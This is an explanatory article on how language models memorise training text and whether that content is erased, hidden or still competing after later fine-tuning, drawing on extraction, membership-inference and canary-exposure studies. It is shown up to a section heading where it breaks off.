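# Why memorised content in language models resists later training, and what this means for repeated fine-tuning

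## What does it mean for a model to memorise, forget or overwrite something?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training on text. Most of what the weights store is general, such as grammar or the usual structure of a contract, but some is specific, such as a poem, a phone number or the name of one person's employer. Memorisation is the storage of such specific training content in the weights. The evidence for it is that the model reproduces the content, or that a test establishes that the model trained on it.

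Developers usually train a model further to correct it or bring it up to date, and each time they change the same weights that hold what it memorised earlier. The older content may fade from the weights, or it may remain there without appearing in the model's answers. A user may not be able to tell which has happened.

### How training changes the weights

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model reads real text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Cross-entropy loss measures how far those probabilities missed. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and for a whole text the losses add up:

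loss = −log p(first token) − log p(second token, given the first) − …

Suppose a training page contains the sentence "Tomas Reuter works for Pellam Shipping", about an invented man. If the model gives the token "Pellam" a probability of 0.001 after "works for", that token adds 6.9 to the loss (in natural logarithms). It would add 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and almost nothing at 0.99.

Training lowers the loss by computing its gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

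new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the current batch

The batch is a small sample of the training texts, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One step on the Reuter page might raise the probability of "Pellam" from 0.001 to 0.002, and repeated training on the same fact might raise it to 0.9. Apart from η, the right-hand side of the formula contains only the current weights and the current batch. It has no term that protects or removes what the model learned from earlier batches, so that older content changes only as a side effect of fitting the new text.

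### Pretraining, fine-tuning and rounds

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a large general body of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at any point during training, and the base model is the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train the model to predict the next token, but they differ in their data.

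However, when the fine-tuning data consists of requests and replies, developers commonly compute the loss on the reply alone. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, point out that the request still affects the update, because the model conditions its predictions on it. But the model is not directly trained to produce the request, so it is trained differently on a name that appears only in requests than on one that appears in replies.

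Many developers fine-tune in rounds, each a cycle of gathering data, training and evaluating. They can restart, which means beginning every round from the same earlier checkpoint, usually the base model, or continue, which means beginning from the weights that the previous round produced. After three rounds of continuing, the weights are the base model plus three successive changes, each built on the ones before. With restarting, the third round's weights are the base model plus one change, and anything useful from the first two rounds is lost unless the developer includes the earlier data in the third round's training set.

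Researchers use both continuing and restarting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) use continuing in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, where they write invented facts into a model one after another, each into weights that the earlier facts have already changed. Schwarzschild and colleagues use restarting. They go back to the base model whenever they vary how often a planted text appears, so no run is affected by the previous one.

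### Three measures of memorisation

Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) note in their survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, that memorisation has no universally accepted definition. Some researchers count only exact copies, while others include facts that the model restates in new words. In practice, the definition depends largely on which test a researcher runs, and three tests are common.

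To test for extraction, the tester gives the model the first k tokens of a passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the next l tokens word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give the example of a training text that reads "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. For ordinary prose, l is usually 50 tokens, roughly 25 English words, which makes an accidental match unlikely. The result also depends on k, because a model that doesn't reproduce a passage after a short opening may do so after a longer one.

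Testers usually have the model choose its most probable token at every position, which is called greedy decoding. This can miss memorised text, because if one token of the passage is only the second most probable, greedy decoding chooses a different token and may never return to the passage. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore sample tokens according to their probabilities and calculate how many attempts it would take to reproduce the passage. If one attempt reproduces it with probability q, then n attempts reproduce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of success.

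Extraction can also count text as memorised when it is not. For example, a model will correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers that it has never seen. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab argue that measuring memorisation requires asking whether the model would produce the same words if it had never seen the passage. They approximate this by training two copies of one checkpoint on nearly the same data, with the passage added for only one copy.

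Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. In the simplest version, described in *Win-k* (2025), the tester computes the model's loss on the text and guesses "yes" if the loss falls below a threshold. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. "Mary had a little lamb" will have a low loss whether or not it was in the data, and a string of random words may keep a high loss even if it was. Stronger versions correct for this by comparing the model with reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) train these on different subsets of the data in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Suppose a text has a loss of 43 in the model under test. If reference models that trained on the text average 42 and those that did not average 55, the text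 was probably in the tested model's training data.

Exposure works on canaries, artificial texts that the tester plants in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the measure. The tester draws a secret at random from a known list of candidates, trains the model, and then ranks every candidate by the probability the model gives it:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

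Say a planted email ends with "four-digit code: 7316". There are 10,000 possible codes, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.29.

- Before training, 7316 happens to rank 5,000th. Its exposure is 13.29 − 12.29 = 1, the typical score of a code that the model has never seen.
- After training it ranks 20th, and its exposure is 13.29 − 4.32 = 8.97. Had it ranked first, it would have reached the maximum, 13.29.
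- After further training on unrelated email it falls to 640th, for an exposure of 13.29 − 9.32 = 3.97.

By the last stage, asking the model for the code would not produce it. But someone who tried the codes from most to least likely, according to the model, would reach it after 640 guesses, compared with about 5,000 for blind guessing. A code the model had never seen would rank in the top 640 by chance roughly one time in sixteen, so testers plant many canaries and look at the typical score.

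Even if the true code ranks first, greedy decoding may not produce it. Suppose the true code is 7316, and the model gives 0 a probability of 0.3 as the first digit, spread evenly over the thousand codes that begin with 0, so that each has a probability of 0.0003. The digit 7 gets only 0.1, but 0.08 of that belongs to 7316. The true code is by far the most probable of the 10,000, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks 0 as the first digit.

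Because the tests differ in sensitivity, "forgotten" has no meaning apart from a test. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, build this into their definition: a model has forgotten an example when, some number of steps after last training on it, a chosen attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. They keep this apart from catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier knowledge or skill caused by training on new data. A model can get worse at a whole task and still carry traces of single examples from it. (Overfitting is different again: the loss on training data falls while the loss on unseen data of the same kind rises.)

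### Three things that can happen to a stored fact

Several pages in the pretraining data name Pellam Shipping as Tomas Reuter's employer, and the base model completes "Tomas Reuter works for" with "Pellam Shipping". Reuter then moves to Orsett Bank. A developer fine-tunes the model on data that includes the new job, and it now answers "Orsett Bank".

The new employer doesn't replace the old one the way typing over a spreadsheet cell would, because a model has no such cell. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the weights and delete it, as one can in a database. When the model gives the new answer, the old one could be in any of three states.

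Pellam may be erased, meaning that no known test can recover it from the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter, idealised definition. Suppose the whole training history were run many times, with Pellam on the original pages in half the runs and some other firm in the rest. The information is gone if nobody could tell from the final weights, at better than chance, which firm had been there, which means that the mutual information between the final weights and the original answer is zero. Nobody can run that experiment on a large model, so in practice we have to use the "no known test" definition.

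Pellam may instead be hidden, meaning that the model no longer produces it but a tester can recover it without showing it to the model again. One way is to recreate the context in which the model first saw the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the model the original source text, cut off just before the name, and separately ask about the same fact in several other phrasings. If the model produces "Pellam" after the source text but never in answer to a plain question, the fact is in the weights but the question doesn't retrieve it.

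Another measure uses probabilities rather than answers. O'Neill and colleagues follow the log-probability of a sentence that states the fact, on a scale where 0 is its value before the model learned the fact and 1 is its value just afterwards. If "Tomas Reuter works for Pellam Shipping" stood at −20 before learning, −6 after it and −11 after later training, then (20 − 11) / (20 − 6), or 64% of the gain, remains. Later training on many sentences of the form "X works for Y" could raise the sentence's log-probability whichever firm it named, so it helps to compare Pellam with firms that had no link to Reuter. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, make a similar comparison in a simplified model of fact storage. They set aside the group of answers that the new training favours and check whether the old correct answer still ranks first among the rest.

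Deeb and Roger use a more forceful test. They retrain the model on some of the facts that earlier training was meant to remove, then ask about others. For Reuter, the tester would briefly fine-tune the model on the former employers of other people whose facts had gone missing in the same way. Those facts contain no clue about Reuter, so if the model answers "Pellam" again, that information was still in its weights.

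The remaining possibility is that Pellam stays beside Orsett as a competing answer. *CoME* (2025) describes this as a situation in which outdated and new knowledge coexist after an edit. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measure it by a margin:

margin = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer)

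If the model gives Orsett a probability of 0.55 and Pellam 0.40, the margin is about 0.32. Greedy decoding then returns Orsett every time, while random sampling returns Pellam in four answers out of ten. Nguyen and colleagues call it "fallback" when a later update pushes the margin to zero or below, so that the old answer ties or wins again. Rewording the question can change both the margin and the winning answer.

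The border between hidden and competing content is not sharp. An old answer that is always slightly less probable than the top answer looks hidden to anyone who checks only the top answer. It is useful to call the old answer competing if the model still assigns it substantial probability when asked the ordinary question, and hidden if it does not.

| Test | Pellam erased | Pellam hidden | Pellam competing |
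|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for Reuter's employer many times, in varied wording | Appears no more often than a guess | Appears no more often than a guess | Appears in some samples or wordings |
| Compare Pellam's probability with that of unconnected firms | No higher | Often higher, but far behind Orsett | Much higher, close to Orsett |
| Give the opening of the old page | Appears no more often than a guess | May return | Likely to return |
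| Retrain on other people's old employers, then ask | Appears no more often than a guess | May return | May overtake Orsett |

### Why a changed answer settles so little

A greedy answer shows which option ranked first but not how far behind the second was. The probability of Pellam could fall from 0.90 to 0.40 or to a millionth, and in both cases the model's answer to a quiz on Reuter's old job would change from right to wrong. Palit and colleagues conclude more generally that we cannot tell from accuracy at one point in training whether knowledge was erased or only hidden.

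A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, rather than because it forgot it. Calderon and colleagues separate these two failures because ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish between them. To claim that later training removed a fact, one therefore needs a measurement from before that training showing that the model had stored it.

Tests can also show that a fact remains in the weights more conclusively than they can show that it was erased. If a test recovers Pellam, but the same test on a model that never saw the old pages does not, the fact was still in the weights. The comparison is needed because a model might guess Pellam, for example if it is the largest employer in Reuter's town. If the test recovers nothing, a longer prompt or heavier retraining might still succeed, so any conclusion that the fact was erased is provisional. The exception is a new model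 trained from scratch without the pages, because it never learned the fact from them. Even then, as Bogen and colleagues observe, the model may produce something similar by generalising from other data.

For a developer who fine-tunes in rounds, it matters when the fact entered the training data. If Reuter's old job was in the pretraining data, the base model holds it, so it is in the starting weights whether the developer restarts from the base model or continues from the previous round. If it first appeared in the data for round two, the developer can restart for round three without that page and get weights that were never trained on the fact. A developer who continues from the round-two weights has to rely on tests like these to find out what has happened to the fact.

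## How is memorising different from overfitting, and how much do models memorise?

Overfitting shows up in the average loss over many texts, whereas memorisation concerns individual texts, which barely affect that average. A model can therefore memorise a text without overfitting. Suppose a model trains on a million emails, one of which contains a four-digit door code that can't be guessed from the rest of the email. Learning the code lowers the loss on that email by about 9, because −log(1/10,000) is 9.2, but has almost no effect on the loss on unseen emails. If the model is also getting better at email in general, its loss on unseen emails keeps falling while it memorises the code.

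Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how much language models memorise before they start to overfit. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) with repeated passes over about 103 million tokens of text. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction given the text before it, and dated the start of overfitting to the first pass after which perplexity on held-out text rose. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises and falls with the loss.) Larger models generally memorised more of the training data before overfitting began. However, this measure can overcount memorisation because it is the same as prediction accuracy. A model will often predict "of" correctly in "the end of the war" whether or not it trained on that sentence.

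The same weakness affects their best-known result. They trained a model once on a held-out batch of text, returned to the ordinary training data, and kept checking what share of the batch's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The share dropped quickly, then levelled off at what they called the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models, and slightly higher when the model had trained on the batch several times. But a model that never saw the batch would also predict many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would predict more of them. Some of the rise with size therefore probably reflects better prediction rather than better retention. Separating the two requires a matching model that never trained on the batch, a design the later Hubble models use.

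Later work supports the finding that larger models forget less but is split on whether they memorise faster. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of zeros and ones, which contain no patterns to learn, and larger models still needed fewer exposures to each string. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and checkpoints. They found that larger models forgot less but did not memorise faster. Part of the disagreement may arise because they tested each model on sequences from its own list of memorised text, and a larger model's list probably includes harder sequences that a smaller model never learned.

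Eichin and colleagues also found that memorisation starts very early. Within the first 1% of training, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's loss on text that the finished model could reproduce separated from its loss on comparable text. By step 10,000 the model predicted over 80% of the tokens in those reproducible sequences, around when its score on a grammar test first levelled off. So a model starts memorising before it has run out of general patterns to learn.

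### What makes a text likely to be memorised

In a classic 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested how much training text could be extracted from the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public dataset. They found three log-linear relationships, meaning that the extractable share of text rises by a fixed amount each time a given factor is multiplied by a fixed number.

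- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points, which works out at nearly 6 points for each doubling.
- **Repetition.** Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, and the share climbed steadily for passages with up to 900 copies.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the test passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450 tokens.

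These percentages come from a sample in which the researchers deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so they are much higher than the rate for the whole Pile. To check that they were measuring memorisation and not just good prediction, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The effect of size may weaken as models get larger. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in Pythia the number of fully memorised sentences grew much more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion.

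Unlike the other two factors, prompt length does not change the model's weights, so a low extraction rate with short prompts is a poor measure of how much the model has stored.

In natural training data these factors are hard to separate, since much-copied text is often formulaic too. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, therefore continued pretraining Pythia checkpoints with new passages inserted at chosen frequencies. After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, even with a batch much smaller than in real pretraining. They also found that most of the passages this model seemed to have memorised from very few copies were templates or slight variants of text that appeared elsewhere. Others were predictable sequences, such as ordered numbers.

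This doesn't rule out memorisation from one exposure. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy observed it in a small model first trained on a large set of other random strings. Eichin and colleagues found memorised Pythia sequences with no more than five exact copies in the training data, but exact matching misses near-copies, so the true number of exposures may be higher. For ordinary pretraining at the sizes tested so far, repetition seems nearly necessary.

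Models also tend to memorise more of a text when it is more compressible. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of their passages, the models usually memorised shorter stretches. A model already assigns fairly high probabilities to much of an ordinary sentence, so training has to raise them less before greedy decoding reproduces the sentence. Later checkpoints, which predict text better, also memorised longer stretches of the same passages. A developer who starts from a stronger model should therefore expect more verbatim memorisation from the same data.

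### How much fits in the weights

Extraction counts passages, but it can't say how much information a model holds in total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this in bits. A model's loss on a text, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is also the number of bits needed to encode the text with the model's help. They define the memorised part as a saving:

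memorised bits = bits needed without the training text's influence − bits needed with the trained model

The first number has to come from a reference model for ordinary text, but it is known exactly for random text. The researchers drew random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model can encode one of these sequences in 104 bits, it must have stored 600 bits about it, because there was no pattern to learn.

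As the dataset grew, the total amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, across models of different sizes. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised this ceiling only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Other estimates also grow in proportion to model size, but they differ in the number of bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy got 0.5 to 1, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 for random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate for facts of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appears 100 times. This dependence on exposure suggests treating 3.6 bits per parameter as what a model can store after very long training on the same data, not what it stores in practice.

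At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. If a good language model still needs an average of 3 bits to encode a token of unseen text, a corpus of 1 trillion tokens contains 3 trillion bits that a model can't predict from general knowledge of language.

3.6 billion ÷ 3 trillion = 0.12%

Even if the model used its whole capacity for verbatim storage and none for grammar or general knowledge, it could hold only about 0.12% of its trillion training tokens, or one in 830. That is still 1.2 billion tokens, enough for 24 million passages of 50 tokens each. The model retains almost nothing of the average page, but it may store a page word for word if the training data contains hundreds of copies. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that a simple loss-based membership test will do no better than chance on the average text once a model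 has trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and this model has trained on 1,000.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. That is about 8 gigabytes of raw text, while the ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter allows only 2.7 gigabytes. Both figures can be right, because a model needs to store a duplicated passage only once and can store predictable text in far fewer bits than the raw text takes up.

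The ratio of data to capacity also helps explain why overfitting is rare in large-scale pretraining. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store every text separately has to rely on patterns that many texts share.

### Why fine-tuning is the riskier stage

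Fine-tuning reverses that ratio. A set of 5,000 examples with 200 tokens each contains 1 million tokens, or about 3 million bits on the assumption above. The 1-billion-parameter model could hold 1,200 times that amount. Pretraining has already used some of this capacity, but doesn't seem to fill it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) fine-tuned a small pretrained model on random sequences, and the model stored 3.95 bits of new material per parameter, some of which may have displaced older content.

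Capacity alone doesn't make a model memorise, but fine-tuning also adds repetition. Developers often make several passes over a small dataset, so the model sees every example repeatedly, which in pretraining happens only with heavily duplicated text. The fine-tuning data is also the last data the model trains on before release. The curve from Tirumala and colleagues shows that forgetting is fastest just after a text leaves the training data, but a model released straight after fine-tuning has not yet forgotten any of its fine-tuning data in this way.

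The data is often more sensitive too. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from a Connecticut hospital system. Diagnostic accuracy improved, but the models also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information from those records.

How much a model memorises depends on the type of training as well as the data. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the answers of a training set and trained the same small set of added weights in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the given answer, stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. A reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own sampled answers stored none of it, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that training could reward.

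### Memorisation begins before validation loss turns up

Developers often decide when to stop fine-tuning by watching the loss on held-out validation data. Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, tested whether this also limits memorisation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 passes on three datasets, one of them made up of private emails, and ran a membership inference test after each pass. At first, validation perplexity fell while the test identified more of the training examples after each pass. Perplexity then stayed flat while the test kept improving, and overfitting began only after that.

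Two models with similar validation scores can also differ greatly in how much they have memorised. On Wikipedia text, Mireshghallah and colleagues got a validation perplexity of 23.1 by training all of the weights and 23.9 by training only the final layer. The membership test identified 19% of the training examples when all of the weights were trained and 82% when only the final layer was.

Newer models show the same early rise. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters for up to eight passes over at most 5,000 examples. Verbatim memorisation jumped in the first few passes, often well before validation perplexity or the task score was at its best. Without countermeasures, the extractable share averaged 12% for a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 26% for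 one with 70 billion. These figures count matches of 20 tokens, which is an easier standard to meet than the usual 50.

Memorisation appears later in training under a stricter standard. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents and found that validation loss fell and then rose again well before the strongest models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of every document. So the first signs of memorisation come before overfitting, but word-for-word recall of a whole dataset may come after it. A stopping rule based on validation loss alone will not detect those first signs.

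There are also good reasons to train past the lowest validation loss. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model trained for 20 passes reached a test perplexity of 16, a sign of heavy overfitting, yet still answered more than 70% of test questions correctly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), repeating the data improved task performance when models were trained on long worked solutions. For that kind of training, the schedule that gives the best model also gives memorisation more time to build up.

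### Some tasks lead to much more memorisation than others

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned the T5-base model for five tasks. They gave it the openings of training inputs and used plagiarism-detection software to check its output for the remaining text, counting paraphrases and condensed versions as well as exact copies. Because some of this text might have been in the pretraining data, they ran the test both before and after fine-tuning.

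| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13.98% | 22.33% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 0.78% | 0.80% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Translation | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Differences between the datasets might have explained the gap, so Zeng and colleagues trained the same model on a single set of customer reviews, once to summarise them and once to classify them. Summarising again led to more memorisation. They attribute this to a summary depending on many more details of the input than a label such as "positive" does. Larger models memorised more in the summarising and dialogue tasks but hardly more in the others.

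Paraphrasing accounted for most of the increase. Exact copying rose by only 0.65 percentage points for summarising and did not rise for dialogue, so a test for verbatim extraction would have missed nearly everything in the second row.

Slack and Al Moubayed found the same ordering but a much smaller gap. In their 2.8-billion-parameter model, 10% of question-answering examples were extractable, compared with 13% for summarising and 14% for following general instructions. The two studies used different models and tests, and the near-zero rates in the table do not show that models rarely memorise question-answering data in general.

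### Does a model need to memorise?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical argument that some memorisation is necessary. He considers classification, where a model learns to attach labels to examples. He says a learning method memorises an example's label if the model gives that label after training on the example but would be unlikely to give it without that example in its training data. His argument rests on the long tail, the large number of rare cases that together make up a sizeable part of real data.

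Suppose 10,000 rare kinds of case each account for 1 in 100,000 examples, and so together make up 10% of the data. In a training set of 100,000 examples, each kind appears once on average, and about 3,700 of them appear exactly once. If no general rule covers those 3,700 kinds, a model that ignores one-off examples will get them wrong when they turn up again, which lowers its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The model can't save capacity by storing only the one-off examples that will matter later, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the rest.

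The argument also applies to facts. No general rule predicts that Tomas Reuter works for Pellam Shipping, so a model that correctly names his employer must have stored it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help with cases the model never saw, because the model can combine what it memorised from several of them.

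It is much less clear that the argument justifies the verbatim copying that extraction tests find. Feldman's theory is about labels, and a model could learn a rare fact without storing the sentence that stated it. Huang and colleagues object that the texts language models memorise are "neither long-tail nor noisy", since they are mostly passages with many copies. For example, Li and colleagues read 400 memorised passages that a medical model had reproduced from clinical guidelines and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer. Others contained drug instructions and advice on patient care, which the developers wanted the model to learn.

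The theory also assumes that rare examples are mostly correct. Training stores a mistyped employer's name that appears once in the same way as a correct but obscure name that appears once. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it's unclear how far the proofs apply to typical datasets.

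## Does memorised text survive the rest of training?

Studies disagree on whether text memorised early in pretraining usually survives the rest of training, which often lasts more than 100,000 gradient steps. One study that followed a 7-billion-parameter model concluded that texts memorised early tend to stay memorised until the end, while controlled experiments found that planted text fades once it stops appearing in the data. Repeated exposure explains much of the disagreement, because common wording such as a licence notice can appear in thousands of other documents, so the model keeps seeing it.

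### The case for persistence

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, studied OLMo-7B, whose training data and checkpoints are public. They took the first 64 tokens of about 1.2 million training documents, prompted 112 evenly spaced checkpoints with the first 32 tokens of each, and checked whether greedy decoding produced the other 32 exactly.

The final checkpoint reproduced 26,423 of these sequences, or 2.19%. Checkpoints from the first 6% of training had already reproduced half of them. Only 1,127 sequences appeared in the output of every checkpoint after the untrained one, and many others disappeared and came back 15 to 20 times. The checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training reproduced 4,722 sequences that the previous checkpoint had not, but all except 129 of those had appeared in the output of an earlier checkpoint.

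The sequences memorised earliest were the most stable. After 5,000 steps the model reproduced 3,096 sequences, and the final checkpoint still reproduced 94% of them. Leybzon and Kervadec describe these early memories as "crystallized" in the weights.

However, they could not find out the order of OLMo's training data, so they didn't know whether the model had already trained on a given document when it reproduced the opening. A rough calculation suggests that it often had not. After 5,000 steps, the model was 0.9% of the way through training. If the documents were well shuffled, it had trained on about 11,000 of the 1.2 million in the sample. At the final success rate of 2.19%, it would have reproduced about 240 of those, but it reproduced 3,096 sequences. Similarly, by the 6% mark it would have trained on only about 1,600 of the 26,423 documents whose openings it eventually reproduced, but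 it had already reproduced about 13,200 openings.

Most of the early successes must therefore have occurred because the same wording appeared in other documents or because the model could predict it from general patterns. Both are likely at the openings of web documents, which often contain licence notices, page headers and stock sales copy. Leybzon and Kervadec removed duplicates only from their own sample, so a sequence could still have many copies in the rest of the training data. The one sequence they describe in detail is marketing text about "a trusted client base".

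Copies elsewhere in the data would also explain the cycles of forgetting and recovery. Leybzon and Kervadec were puzzled that a model could recover a sequence it had thoroughly forgotten, because the only cause they could think of was training on it again. If near-copies were scattered through the data, the model was in effect being trained on the sequence again.

The study is still good evidence that a model learns common wording early and mostly keeps it. It does not show that a text seen once or twice near the start of training will still be memorised at the end, which is the case that matters for a private email or a phone number.

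### Linking each text to its place in training

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation. The models' developers published the exact order of the training data, so researchers can compare texts that the model saw early with texts that it saw late. The paper tested the first 64 tokens of every training sequence and found that the counts of memorised sequences closely fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when events occur at random at a constant rate. If later text were more likely to stay in memory, the final batches would have contained more memorised sequences than the first ones.

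Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, reached a different answer for the same family of models. They asked how much better a model predicts a text than it would have done without training on it. They estimated this with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorisation = rise in log-probability of the trained texts − rise in log-probability of held-out texts

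Both rises start from the last checkpoint before the model trained on the texts. Suppose the trained texts have gained 60 by some later checkpoint and the held-out texts have gained 45. The model's general improvement at predicting text accounts for 45 of the 60, and training on those texts accounts for the other 15.

Every group of batches had a measurable effect just after the model trained on it. The effect then shrank and levelled off after about 25,000 steps, and more of it remained in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, no measurable effect lasted. At the end of the first pass over the data, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the strongest effects.

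Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this pattern. Pythia's learning rate rose briefly and then fell along a cosine curve. Large updates make the model learn the current batch more strongly, but they also disturb more of what it learned earlier. Updates near the end of training are small, so recently learned text stays largely intact. Pythia's changing learning rate also invalidates one argument in Leybzon and Kervadec's OLMo study. They found similar but weaker trends when they repeated the work on a Pythia model, and took this as a sign that the learning rate was not responsible because they believed Pythia's was constant.

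Both Pythia results can be right because they concern different texts. The first is a count of sequences that the model reproduces exactly. Many of those have copies throughout the data, so we can learn little from the position of any one copy. Lesci and colleagues used models trained on a deduplicated dataset and averaged over randomly chosen texts, most of which the models had probably seen only once.

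### Planting text and then withdrawing it

The cleanest way to test forgetting is to plant a text, stop training on it, and keep testing the model. Jagielski and colleagues did this in two ways, which they call Inject and Poison. In Inject, they train on ordinary data up to a chosen step, insert the planted examples, and then return to ordinary data. In Poison, they mix the planted examples in from the start and remove them at a chosen step. Poison resembles pretraining on data that includes something sensitive, then fine-tuning on other data. In both cases, they compare the model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on the planted examples.

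They found forgetting in all three kinds of model that they tried:

- **Images.** They injected planted images 10 times each into the training of an image classifier. A membership inference test was nearly always right just afterwards. After ten more passes over the ordinary data, about 65% of its "yes" answers were right, where guessing would give 50%.
- **Speech.** They planted spoken canaries 20 times each in a speech recognition dataset and removed them after 50,000 steps. Average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries that the model had never heard.
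- **Text.** They injected canaries made of random tokens into the training of a 110-million-parameter language model, with up to 100 copies of each. Exposure reached 2 and returned to the untrained level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

The language model result is the weakest of the three. An exposure of 2 means the true secret ranked only in the top quarter of the candidates, so there was very little to forget. The model was small, the canaries contained no familiar patterns, and all the copies were in a single batch, so the model had only one gradient step to learn them. The speech experiment is a better guide to what happens to content a model has learned well.

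Repetition slowed forgetting in all three. For images, the test did better 20,000 steps after an injection of ten copies than 200 steps after an injection of one. The model also forgot unusual images (those a fully trained model would get wrong) more slowly than typical ones.

A sharp change in the learning rate also affected how long memorised images lasted. The image classifier's learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value at the 60th pass. Images injected just before the drop lasted much longer than usual, because every later update was about a tenth of the size of the one that had stored them. Using a higher or lower rate throughout training made little difference.

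### Planting text in larger language models

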